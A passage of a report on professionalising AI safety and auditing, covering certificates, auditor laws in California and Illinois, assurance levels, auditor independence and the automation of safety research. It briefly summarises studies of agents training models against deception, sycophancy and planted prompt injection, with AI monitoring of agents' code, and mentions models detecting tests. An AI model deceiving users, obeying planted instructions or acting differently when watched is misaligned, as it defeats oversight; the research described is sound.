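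Nearly all the interviewees thought certification would help, but they described several ways it could fail. Clients may be unable to tell a demanding certificate from one that requires little. A certificate takes so long to design that its content may be outdated by the time the first candidates sit the exam. Someone with a general certificate may wrongly believe she can assess a system used in medicine or finance, and approve one that is dangerous in that field.

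Experienced people may also not bother to get a certificate. Suppose a field has 30 experienced auditors who already have all the clients they want, and 70 newcomers. The 30 skip the exam, and 40 of the 70 pass. Every certificate holder is then a newcomer, so a client who insists on the certificate rules out all 30 experienced auditors. Groves and colleagues warn that a certificate could in this way become a sign that someone lacks practical experience. A scheme's founders could avoid this by persuading respected auditors to take the exam first, or by certifying them on their record, as ISC2 did with at least one early holder of its security certificate.

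Fifteen interviews can't show how common any of these opinions is, and several interviewees had a stake in certification. The study also couldn't compare the work of certified and uncertified auditors. Its conclusion that certification would solve only part of the problem is still credible, because some of the people who described certification's limits stood to gain from it.

### Why certification tends to mature late

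The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, asked experts in fields including cybersecurity, aerospace, nuclear safety, medical devices, bioethics and sustainability how certification had worked for them. Its *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reported that certification was "consistently one of the final governance elements to mature". Principles, technical standards and ways of checking against those standards had to develop first.

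This finding holds for engineering and nuclear power if "mature" means trustworthy, although some of their history seems to contradict it. Both fields had credentials long before those credentials were a reliable sign of competence. Wyoming registered engineers in 1907, decades before there were good exams, and American reactor operators had licences before Three Mile Island. AI safety could easily have a certificate by 2030 that doesn't deserve much trust until 2040.

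CDEI argued that discussing certification while the standards were still developing would give governments more time to find a suitable model and make the two fit together. Britain has followed this advice fairly closely. Its consortium includes the national standards and accreditation bodies and is drafting a code and a list of skills before any exam.

The review also warned that when several organisations compete to sell certificates, one can attract candidates by making its certificate easier to get. If others respond by lowering their requirements, the result is what CDEI calls a "race to the bottom", and customers lose trust in good certificates along with bad ones. Schemes for certifying sustainable products try to prevent this by hearing complaints, and an effective system can remove a certifier that performs badly. AI assurance has several competing certificates, and so far nobody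 has the power to remove one.

### The certificates on sale

The certificate with the name closest to "AI safety" is the Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE). The Cloud Security Alliance, an association for people who secure online computing services, developed it with Northeastern University in Boston. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Be the First to Explore CSA's AI Safety Certification* announced a launch in late 2025 and promoted it as the industry's first trusted AI safety certification programme. Candidates work through online modules and take an exam. The title "Expert" overstates what this demonstrates, especially as the announcement listed no required experience.

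Three other certificates come from bodies that have been examining people for longer. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers one in AI governance. ISACA, which certifies computer auditors, offers one in auditing AI. Several training companies, including PECB, certify people to audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI.

| Certificate | Entry requirements | What it tests |
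|---|---|---|
| Trusted AI Safety Expert (Cloud Security Alliance) | None listed before launch | Governance, risk, security and compliance |
| AI Governance Professional (IAPP) | None | Laws, standards and how to govern the development and use of AI |
| Advanced in AI Audit (ISACA) | An existing audit qualification, such as ISACA's own | AI governance and risk, AI operations, and audit techniques |
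| ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor (PECB) | For the full title, five years' work, two of them in managing AI, and 300 hours of auditing | How to audit a company's system for managing AI |

None of the four seems to require a candidate to test a frontier model. The IAPP and ISACA exams are multiple-choice, which can check whether someone knows what a red-team exercise is but not whether she could run one. The PECB title requires the most experience, and the 300 hours have to be real audits, but those audits examine an organisation's procedures. A lead auditor could establish that a developer has a written process for approving a model's release and that the right people signed the form, but she wouldn't be qualified to judge the quality of the tests they relied on.

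Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed thought ISO/IEC 42001 was too weak even as a standard for procedures, because it often requires only that a procedure exist. One auditor said a company could meet some of its criteria with very little work or an enormous amount, and that "if I could build a Walmart between the two, then it's not really useful". A company with no risk process would still learn something from failing such an audit, and some other interviewees thought even an imperfect standard was a step forward.

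Nobody seems to regularly publish how many people hold these four certificates or which employers ask for them, so it's hard to tell whether they matter to anyone's career. Such figures would also be weak evidence about AI safety in particular, because the most likely customers are privacy officers, computer auditors and security staff whose employers have started using AI.

As Abbott's account would predict, established occupations are claiming the new work. Associations of privacy specialists, computer auditors and security specialists already have examiners, paying members and customers who recognize them, so they can offer an AI certificate within a year or two. A new association of AI safety specialists would have to build all of this from scratch. Its best opportunity would be to examine people in work the other associations don't cover, such as finding out whether an unfamiliar model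 behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested.

### Associations and their powers

Auditors have more associations to choose from than researchers do. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors offers training and has codes of conduct. According to Groves and colleagues, ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes criteria for auditing AI, and BABL AI, an auditing company, both train and certify auditors. A certifier can refuse or withdraw its certificate, but a person who loses it may go on auditing, and a client who never asked about the certificate may never find out.

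The closest thing AI safety researchers have to a professional body is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. It is mainly a scholarly society that brings people together and argues for safer AI, and nobody needs its approval to do research. Two older computing bodies, BCS and the Association for Computing Machinery, have stronger formal powers. Both have codes, hear complaints about members and can expel them. But a safety researcher at a frontier developer doesn't need to belong to either, and her employer probably wouldn't notice if she gave up her membership.

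An association can therefore do little to punish a member. An auditor expelled from an AI auditors' association loses a line on her CV but can keep working, unlike a doctor removed from the medical register. Two people interviewed for *Going pro?* suggested that regulators should act against certified auditors who violate professional norms. In Britain, whoever keeps the proposed register could do this if public bodies agreed to hire only people on it. Until something like that happens, even a well-written code will not be enforceable.

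This matters more for auditors than for technical researchers, because audits often depend on confidential access, so other people can't repeat them.

### Can shared norms come first?

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", even though they had no professional body to organise them and many of their employers compete fiercely. They may already share some of the norms of a profession without having its institutions.

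A professional norm is an expectation about how members do their work, held strongly enough that colleagues think less of someone who breaks it. The letter is good evidence that many people inside the industry will take a common position in public, but weaker evidence of a norm, because signing a letter doesn't commit anyone to doing anything differently. An evaluator also can't use a view about how fast the industry should move to decide how long to spend on a test or when to refuse to sign a report.

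The signatories don't form a profession either. Glass.ai counted 373 safety staff at four leading developers, and even if all of them had signed, they would have been only about a third of the signatories. The rest would have had other jobs or worked at other companies. That may make the letter more persuasive as a statement about the industry, since the signatories weren't just safety staff promoting their own importance. But it suggests a concern shared by AI workers in general more than the standards of an occupation that could admit and expel members.

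Agreement among the industry's leaders has similar limits. That September, King Charles brought senior figures from the AI sector together at Dumfries House in Scotland for discussions that led to a set of principles, published in December. According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the principles call for prudence at the frontier and human accountability, and deliberately don't prescribe a system of regulation. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them but said engineers still had to turn them into practice, including by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. It would be hard to prove that anyone had broken the principles as they stand.

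The practices of independent evaluators are better evidence of working norms. METR refuses money from frontier developers, and the outside reviewers of OpenAI's breach and Anthropic's risk report disclosed how much each company controlled what they could see or publish. No code required any of this. The evaluators presumably did it to keep the trust of readers they respected, and professional norms work through that kind of pressure.

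These habits can spread quickly while the field is small. Most of the 100 or so evaluators in McAleese's count could know one another by reputation. If there were 1,700 in 2040, many would never have met the people who started the habits, and some would work for firms that depend on a developer's repeat business. A firm that kept quiet about an awkward restriction might win contracts from one that insisted on disclosing it, and colleagues' disapproval of the first firm would not make up for the second firm's lost income.

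Writing the norms down would help at that point, but doing so in detail can take a long time. ISC2 has had a code of ethics for decades, but only in February 2026 did it add a fuller code of professional conduct, covering topics including competence and reporting concerns. Almost 1,400 volunteers helped develop it, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber association launches code of conduct for security pros*. ISC2 expects to keep amending it as new problems arise.

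AI evaluators could begin with a much shorter code. The British consortium is writing its code now and could require every audit report to state who paid for the work, what access the auditors had and what the client removed. The best evaluators already disclose this information, and an outsider could check from the report whether an auditor had at least addressed each point.

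## Do laws and audits create steady demand for AI safety professionals?

Of the three American states with laws on frontier AI, only Illinois requires developers to hire independent auditors, starting in 2028. Few companies are likely to meet its threshold, so several dozen people could probably do the work. California has passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires frontier developers to hire one. A much larger market may develop for checking ordinary AI products, though most people in it would have little to do with preventing severe harm.

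### Why compulsory customers matter

In 1900, Parliament made every registered British company appoint an auditor, which gave accountants regular work even though the law didn't require most auditors to be qualified until 1948. The US Securities Act of 1933 had a similar effect by requiring companies that sold shares to the public to have an independent accountant certify their accounts.

A compulsory annual audit helps an occupation mainly because the customer can't cancel it in a bad year. A firm with 50 audits this year can expect about 50 next year, so it can hire graduates, put them on routine checks under a senior auditor, and pay for their exams. AI evaluators can't plan that far ahead. METR, for example, depends on donors for money and on developers for access, and either group could withdraw its support. If AI audits recurred every year, firms would have a reason to provide the supervised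 practice that the field lacks.

Legislators can also take the demand away. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made auditors check American companies' internal financial controls as well as their accounts. Smaller companies complained about the cost, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted many of them from this extra check.

### California's auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts a "covered" AI audit to register first with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit checks the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

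Getting onto the register looks easy. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must provide its business details, a description of its services, any certificates it holds and an account of how it conducts audits. The auditor doesn't have to pass an exam or have a minimum amount of experience.

Registered auditors can't audit a system they helped to build, or take on a client if a financial or business tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They can't assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the client within the previous 12 months. Their audit reports must disclose any important gaps in the evidence or in their access. Anyone can report misconduct, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who report them. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to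 the attorney general.

This comes closer to an enforceable code than anything the AI auditors' associations have, because an auditor removed from the register can't legally go on selling covered audits. However, the legislature weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with clients. An earlier draft barred them from doing so for a year after the audit, but the enacted law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit. An auditor who plans to apply to the client as soon as the audit ends might therefore hesitate to write a critical report.

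Accountants who follow their own profession's standards automatically satisfy the law's rules on independence and reporting, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This sensibly avoids duplicate rules, but it also gives accounting firms an advantage in a new market.

Registration could also be expensive for small auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an official estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, the average fee would be $50,000 to $100,000 a year. That would be a much heavier burden for a five-person evaluation group than for a large accounting firm.

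The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary scheme in which auditors can apply to become "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), a designation that means the state recognises their expertise in assessing AI risks. Companies, partnerships, universities, non-profits and individuals can all apply. *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes an earlier plan to create a commission to write safety standards. Some summaries still mention this commission, but the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the work to the existing Government Operations Agency.

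By 1 January 2028, the agency must develop its criteria for designating IVOs and its procedures for suspending them. It has to consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise and are free from their clients' control. An IVO may charge clients market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result. The law sets no date for the first designation.

SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) or undergo an audit, so Sen. Jerry McNerney's office overstates the law when it presents it as establishing independent evaluations of AI. Developers do have one reason to volunteer under the law. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit that followed a recognised standard as relevant evidence, though not as proof that the developer acted properly. How much demand this creates will depend on how useful developers'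 lawyers think such evidence is.

### The annual audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires "large frontier developers" to hire an independent auditor every year. These are companies that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later.

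The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on managing catastrophic risk, above all the rule that it publish a safety framework and follow it. For example, if a developer promised in its framework to test whether its models can help with biological weapons before each release, the auditor would check that the tests took place and that the right managers saw the results. The auditor wouldn't have to decide whether the tests were any good. A developer with vague promises might therefore pass more easily than one with demanding promises, although every framework has to address ten topics, including the risks of using models inside the company.

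An auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably meet that condition by hiring a few specialists. The law requires no particular certificate, and it calls for audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI.

Disclosure is one of the law's strengths. The report must describe the auditor's methods, list everyone who took part and disclose any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it, which makes a named person answerable, as an engineer's seal does. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. But the audit happens only once a year and doesn't have to come before any particular release, so a missing signature wouldn't delay a release.

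Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that neither California nor New York requires independent audits of frontier developers. Illinois also makes large developers run an anonymous reporting channel and update employees monthly on the concerns they raise. These rules give in-house safety staff a little of the protection that outside auditors also need.

The law firm Cooley sees the audit rule as part of a wider change in which governments ask companies to show that their safety processes work rather than just document them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) cites the EU's Digital Services Act as one precedent. That act requires large online platforms to commission yearly audits, and accounting and consulting firms did most of the first ones. These firms may well do most of the Illinois audits too, hiring AI safety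 specialists as subcontractors.

The demand in Illinois may not last in its present form. If the federal government adopts equivalent rules on incident reporting and audits, developers can follow those instead, which would preserve the demand for auditors. But Congress could also override state laws without requiring audits itself.

### A White House promise and Europe's assessors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), so a company that dropped its auditor would risk embarrassment but not a fine. It also doesn't seem to count as an equivalent federal rule in Illinois, because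 such a rule has to require audits.

Illinois law will probably cover most of the signatories anyway, and one team could do much of the work for both the law and the accord. So the accord may bring some audits forward from 2028 without adding many auditors.

The EU's AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before a company puts a high-risk AI system on the market. Companies can assess most of these systems themselves, including those for loans and social benefits, although Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes the assessment as an external check. They need an outside assessor, or "notified body", mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already require one, such as many medical devices. The EU has delayed the rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to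 the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Notified bodies will mostly employ product-safety engineers who learn about AI. A separate EU code of practice for general-purpose models is closer to frontier safety. Developers that sign it agree to use independent external evaluators for their riskiest models. They are exempt if they search and can't find anyone qualified, so a shortage of evaluators can reduce the demand for them.

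### Four levels of assurance

None of these laws defines how thorough a frontier audit should be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors see more, take less on trust and can draw stronger conclusions.

| Level | Time | What auditors can examine | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of one system, plus limited internal information | A small team that can test for dangerous abilities |
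| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, internal documents, past incidents and staff in several departments | An accredited organisation, with specialists in areas such as security and biology |
| AAL-3 | Several years, continuously | Every model, system and safety decision, plus records of computing use | Several accredited auditors, themselves subject to inspection |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections of buildings and hardware | Independent teams, probably with government involvement and security clearances |

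An AAL-1 team might report that it spent three weeks testing a model and found no sign that the model could reliably help with a new kind of cyberattack. The team would have to take the company's word for how the model was trained. An AAL-2 team would repeat some of the company's own tests and interview staff to find out whether managers followed the release policy. It could catch carelessness but might miss a well-planned fraud. AAL-3 is meant to catch most concealment, and AAL-4 is meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive its auditors.

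The levels also address the risk that an accurate report on one model could mislead people about the company. A developer's public chatbot might be well protected while a more powerful internal model has few safeguards, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its security, management and use of computing power. This takes accountants, lawyers and security testers as well as machine-learning researchers, with a lead auditor responsible for all of them.

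In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought companies could already reach AAL-1, and could reach AAL-2 by mid-2026 if they invested in it. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They gave 2027 as a very uncertain date for the higher levels. Even the AAL-2 estimate now looks optimistic, since the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach that summer couldn't run the main model involved.

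The proposal accompanied the launch of AVERI, a non-profit research institute that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it plans some pilot audits but doesn't intend to become a regular auditor, so it may increase demand for auditors without adding many itself. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for evaluation organisations or an AI insurance company, which could benefit from compulsory audits. This is a reason for caution about the paper's case for more auditing, but less so about its fairly frank account of what each level can't detect.

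### How many auditors would this take?

Suppose that eight developers need audits. An auditor works 48 weeks a year and spends two-thirds of that time, or 32 weeks, on audits. The rest goes on training and developing new tests. The number of auditors required is then

auditors = developers × audits per developer × staff per audit × weeks per audit ÷ 32.

All the figures in the table except the results are assumptions. The "legal compliance" row is a guess at what Illinois requires. The staffing in the other rows is roughly consistent with the cost estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing* if an auditor costs $400,000 a year. The paper estimates $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3.

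| Type of audit | Audits per developer each year | Staff per audit | Weeks per audit | Auditors for 8 developers | Auditors for 20 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance | 1 | 8 | 12 | 24 | 60 |
| AAL-1, for each major release | 4 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 90 |
| AAL-2 | 1 | 10 | 26 | 65 | about 160 |
| AAL-3 | 1, continuous | 12 | 48 | 144 | 360 |

Giving eight developers an AAL-1 audit of every major release and a yearly AAL-2 audit would take about 100 people. McAleese counted roughly that many people at evaluation organisations in 2025, and they were already busy.

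In the longer term, though, frontier audits would create few jobs. If the number of evaluators grew by 21% a year, there would be 1,700 in 2040, and even AAL-3 audits of 20 developers would employ only about a fifth of them. The staffing assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but that wouldn't make these audits a large source of jobs. Audits would employ thousands of specialists only if governments made them compulsory for many more companies, or if insurers and corporate customers insisted on them.

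Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to increase both the demand for audits and the supply of auditors. Governments could buy AI for health and defence only if it had passed an audit. They could also settle which AI risks ordinary insurance policies cover, which would give companies with uninsured risks a reason to buy specialist cover and insurers a reason to ask for audits. To increase the supply of auditors, the evaluation organisations would set up an accreditation programme with a basic qualification and extra endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity. People without the qualification could still do limited technical tasks under a lead auditor.

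This division of labour would make good use of scarce people. If each AAL-2 team of ten needed one lead auditor, about seven leads could handle eight developers. Professors, postdocs and graduate students could do some of the testing part time and learn how audits work. Leads would be harder to find because they need enough technical judgement to notice a bad test and enough experience of companies to tell when a manager is evading a question.

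Legal risk may also deter auditors. A critical report could lower a developer's share price, and the developer could sue an audit firm that has a tiny fraction of its money. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. They also warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm from problems the audit should have caught. Overly broad protection would remove one of the few penalties for careless work.

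### Can a developer pay for an honest audit?

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. State law forbids making the fee depend on the audit's result, but an auditor who upsets the developer may still lose next year's contract.

Financial auditing has the same problem. American rules already barred accountants from making an audit fee depend on the result when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding huge debts. But its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from other services, such as consulting. Before 2002, accounting firms mostly reviewed each other's work, and Deloitte gave Andersen's quality controls a clean report around the time Enron failed.

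Companies still pay for their own audits under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but the act changed much else about auditing. The table compares its rules with those for AI auditors.

| Safeguard | American public companies since 2002 | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee can't depend on the result | Yes, as before 2002 | Yes | Not stated, but a general independence rule probably covers it |
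| Auditor can't sell most kinds of consulting to the client | Yes | Not stated | Bars auditing one's own work; other consulting falls under the general rule |
| Directors independent of management choose the auditor | Yes | No | No |
| Lead auditor changes regularly | Every five years | No | No |
| A public body routinely inspects auditors | Yes | No | No, but an agency can investigate complaints |

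The new AI laws thus resemble American auditing before 2002 in some important ways. California could improve on this without a new law because AB 1405 lets the agency adopt more professional standards for auditors who aren't accountants.

The effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on audit quality is harder to establish. The number of companies correcting their published accounts rose until 2006, then fell by more than half over the next decade. The rise may have been a good sign, since stricter checks uncovered old errors. The fall is consistent with better accounts, but companies may also have become more reluctant to admit mistakes.

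The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. The PCAOB found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. It picks many audits because they are risky, and a poor audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Still, these rates are high after two decades of inspection. The act probably made bad audits easier to find without removing the incentives that produce them.

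Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI. It would be a non-profit, which could pay more than the government does. It would set standards, which the government would approve, and it would inspect auditors and withdraw their credentials. Several governments could appoint its board, with many members from outside AI and auditing, to make it harder for any one government or the industry to control.

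Like an investigation board for AI, such a body would have to recruit from the few people it oversaw. Such close ties have caused trouble for the PCAOB, even though auditing is a much larger profession. KPMG hired some former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

Another proposed safeguard would stop auditors from depending on one client. Some financial rules treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. If eight developers paid equal fees, even a firm that audited all of them would get 12.5% of its audit income from each. If four firms had two clients each, every client would provide half of its auditor's audit income. Audit firms would need a lot of other business to stay below the limit, so the rule would favour large accounting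 firms over specialists such as METR.

The rule would not have caught Andersen either. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as a warning about auditors who get most of their revenue from a few large clients, but Enron provided well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, though it was the Houston office's largest client. Any limit for AI auditors should therefore also apply to how much a particular office or lead auditor depends on a client.

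Changing who chooses and pays the auditor looks more promising. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

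The experiment introduced several changes together, so it can't show how much the payment mattered by itself. Measuring smoke is also far easier than judging a frontier model, and repeating a measurement costs little. But a state could copy the basic arrangement by collecting a fee from each developer and assigning its auditor from an approved list. An auditor who wrote a critical report could then still expect work the following year, which would protect auditors' independence and make demand steadier. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives to client payment by the end of 2026, but neither California nor Illinois adopted one.

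### The larger market for ordinary AI

The UK government expects far more growth in AI assurance as a whole than frontier audits could provide. In its 2025 roadmap, which led to the British consortium on professional standards, it estimated that the country's assurance market was worth £1.01 billion in 2024 and could reach £18.8 billion by 2035, which would mean growth of about 30% a year.

The estimate assumes that Britain deals with the barriers to adopting AI. If hospitals and banks use less AI than the government hopes, they will need fewer people to check it. If the market grew by 15% a year, half the estimated rate, it would be worth only about £4.7 billion in 2035.

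The 2024 market comes to about £81,000 of revenue for each of the 12,500 people already doing the work. If revenue per person stayed the same, a market of £18.8 billion would employ about 233,000 people, and one of £4.7 billion about 58,000. Some of their skills, such as documenting evidence and handling difficult clients, would carry over to frontier audits. If only one in a hundred of the 58,000 could learn to evaluate frontier models, those 580 people would be more than enough to staff AAL-3 audits of 20 developers.

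## Will AI do the work that the profession would be trained for?

The staffing estimates for frontier audits assume that people run the tests. AI agents can already do much of the routine work of safety research, and they will probably do most of it long before 2040. They are much worse at deciding what to study and at noticing that their evidence doesn't support their conclusion, though nobody knows how long that will last. People who train mainly to run experiments may find that the job no longer exists by the time they qualify.

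### Ten failures with ready-made tests

The strongest evidence of automation so far comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic and UC Berkeley. They asked AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to retrain a small model to reduce ten types of language model misbehavior, such as deceiving users, agreeing with their mistakes or obeying instructions that an attacker has planted in a document.

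Five agents worked on each failure at once. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method, described it in a short paper and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the model and shared the result with all five agents. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours. They never saw the test questions. They were also not allowed to copy a stronger model's answers, and another AI system read their code to check that they didn't.

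For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new result − original result) / (perfect result − original result).

A model that was honest in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards would score one half. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests using a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by preparing the model for a single test. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

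For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's results on a test the agents didn't know about. The methods Chen and colleagues picked for further trials kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

They then asked 28 researchers for ideas. The researchers had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They were paid $150 an hour for up to eight hours per idea, and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

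Chen and colleagues don't call this a direct comparison, because the researchers had one attempt each and never saw a result. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, and luck inflates the best score in a large group. If 150 equally good methods differed in score only by chance, the top score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. On three of the seven failures, every human idea scored zero because it either damaged the model's general abilities or failed to improve scores on all the tests. A single trial run would have shown the researcher the problem.

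The costs are also closer than they look. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $960, not much less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. Neither figure includes the computing power for training. For roughly similar sums, the agents produce about 150 tested methods and the researcher produces one untested idea.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the human ideas and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which should worry senior researchers more than the previous result. However, all the agents had read the same published research. When the researchers removed that reading from one run, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. So the agents seem to need what people have already discovered, even if they don't need a person to tell them where to start.

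All ten failures already had public tests, but somebody has to notice a new kind of failure and work out how to measure it before agents can start improving the score.

### Open questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions that gave them no score to improve. The questions came from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives have changed. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to run the AI model, and more money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

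The agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed servers without help. But the researchers gave the agents' papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents began with sensible hypotheses, much like the authors' own first ideas. They tested these on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped the most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours and never returned to them. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. One agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such method would work.

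The same Claude models did very well for Chen and colleagues, so the difference in results probably comes from the task. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found much the same faults.

Two questions are a very small sample, though. The graders had spent months on their own answers and knew that an AI system had written the papers. Some of the core team disclosed that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its ability to do frontier AI research. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors, so expert opinion about what AI can't do is an unreliable basis for a fourteen-year training plan.

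### Inside OpenAI

Figures from OpenAI show routine work moving quickly to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028, and expects it to work on safety as well as on making models more capable.

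OpenAI's November update to *Research acceleration* estimated that agents working alone completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. If the odds of success on the shorter tasks kept growing at the same pace, agents would complete about 87% of them by the end of 2027.

That projection could easily be too high. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may reflect which tasks researchers chose to hand over. Success rates also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work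 that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

People still supplied most of the ideas. OpenAI's safety monitoring researchers credited people with every idea they named for both GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. Researchers who work on the first stage of training had said the same about the September model, but for the November one they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reports that one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead for long. These are a few employees' impressions, but they suggest that safety researchers shouldn't count on always being the ones who supply the ideas.

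### What the forecasts mean for a trainee

Forecasts of when AI could do all of this work differ by more than twenty years, partly because they predict different milestones. The latest predicted date comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), a survey of experts conducted in April and May 2026. It asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that it arrives before 2100. Their median date, assuming it does, was 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance by then.

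Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is at the other extreme. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #194* in November that Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now puts an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, in 2027. Many forecasters had shortened their estimates after METR published a report on how much AI is speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz thinks they shortened them too much, although he sees a substantial risk of passing a point of no return in 2027.

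The table assumes that someone starts training in January 2027 and needs one to two years to reach a first research job.

| Source | What would arrive | When | Where the trainee would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion | 2027 | Still in training |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 | Still in training or just starting a first job |
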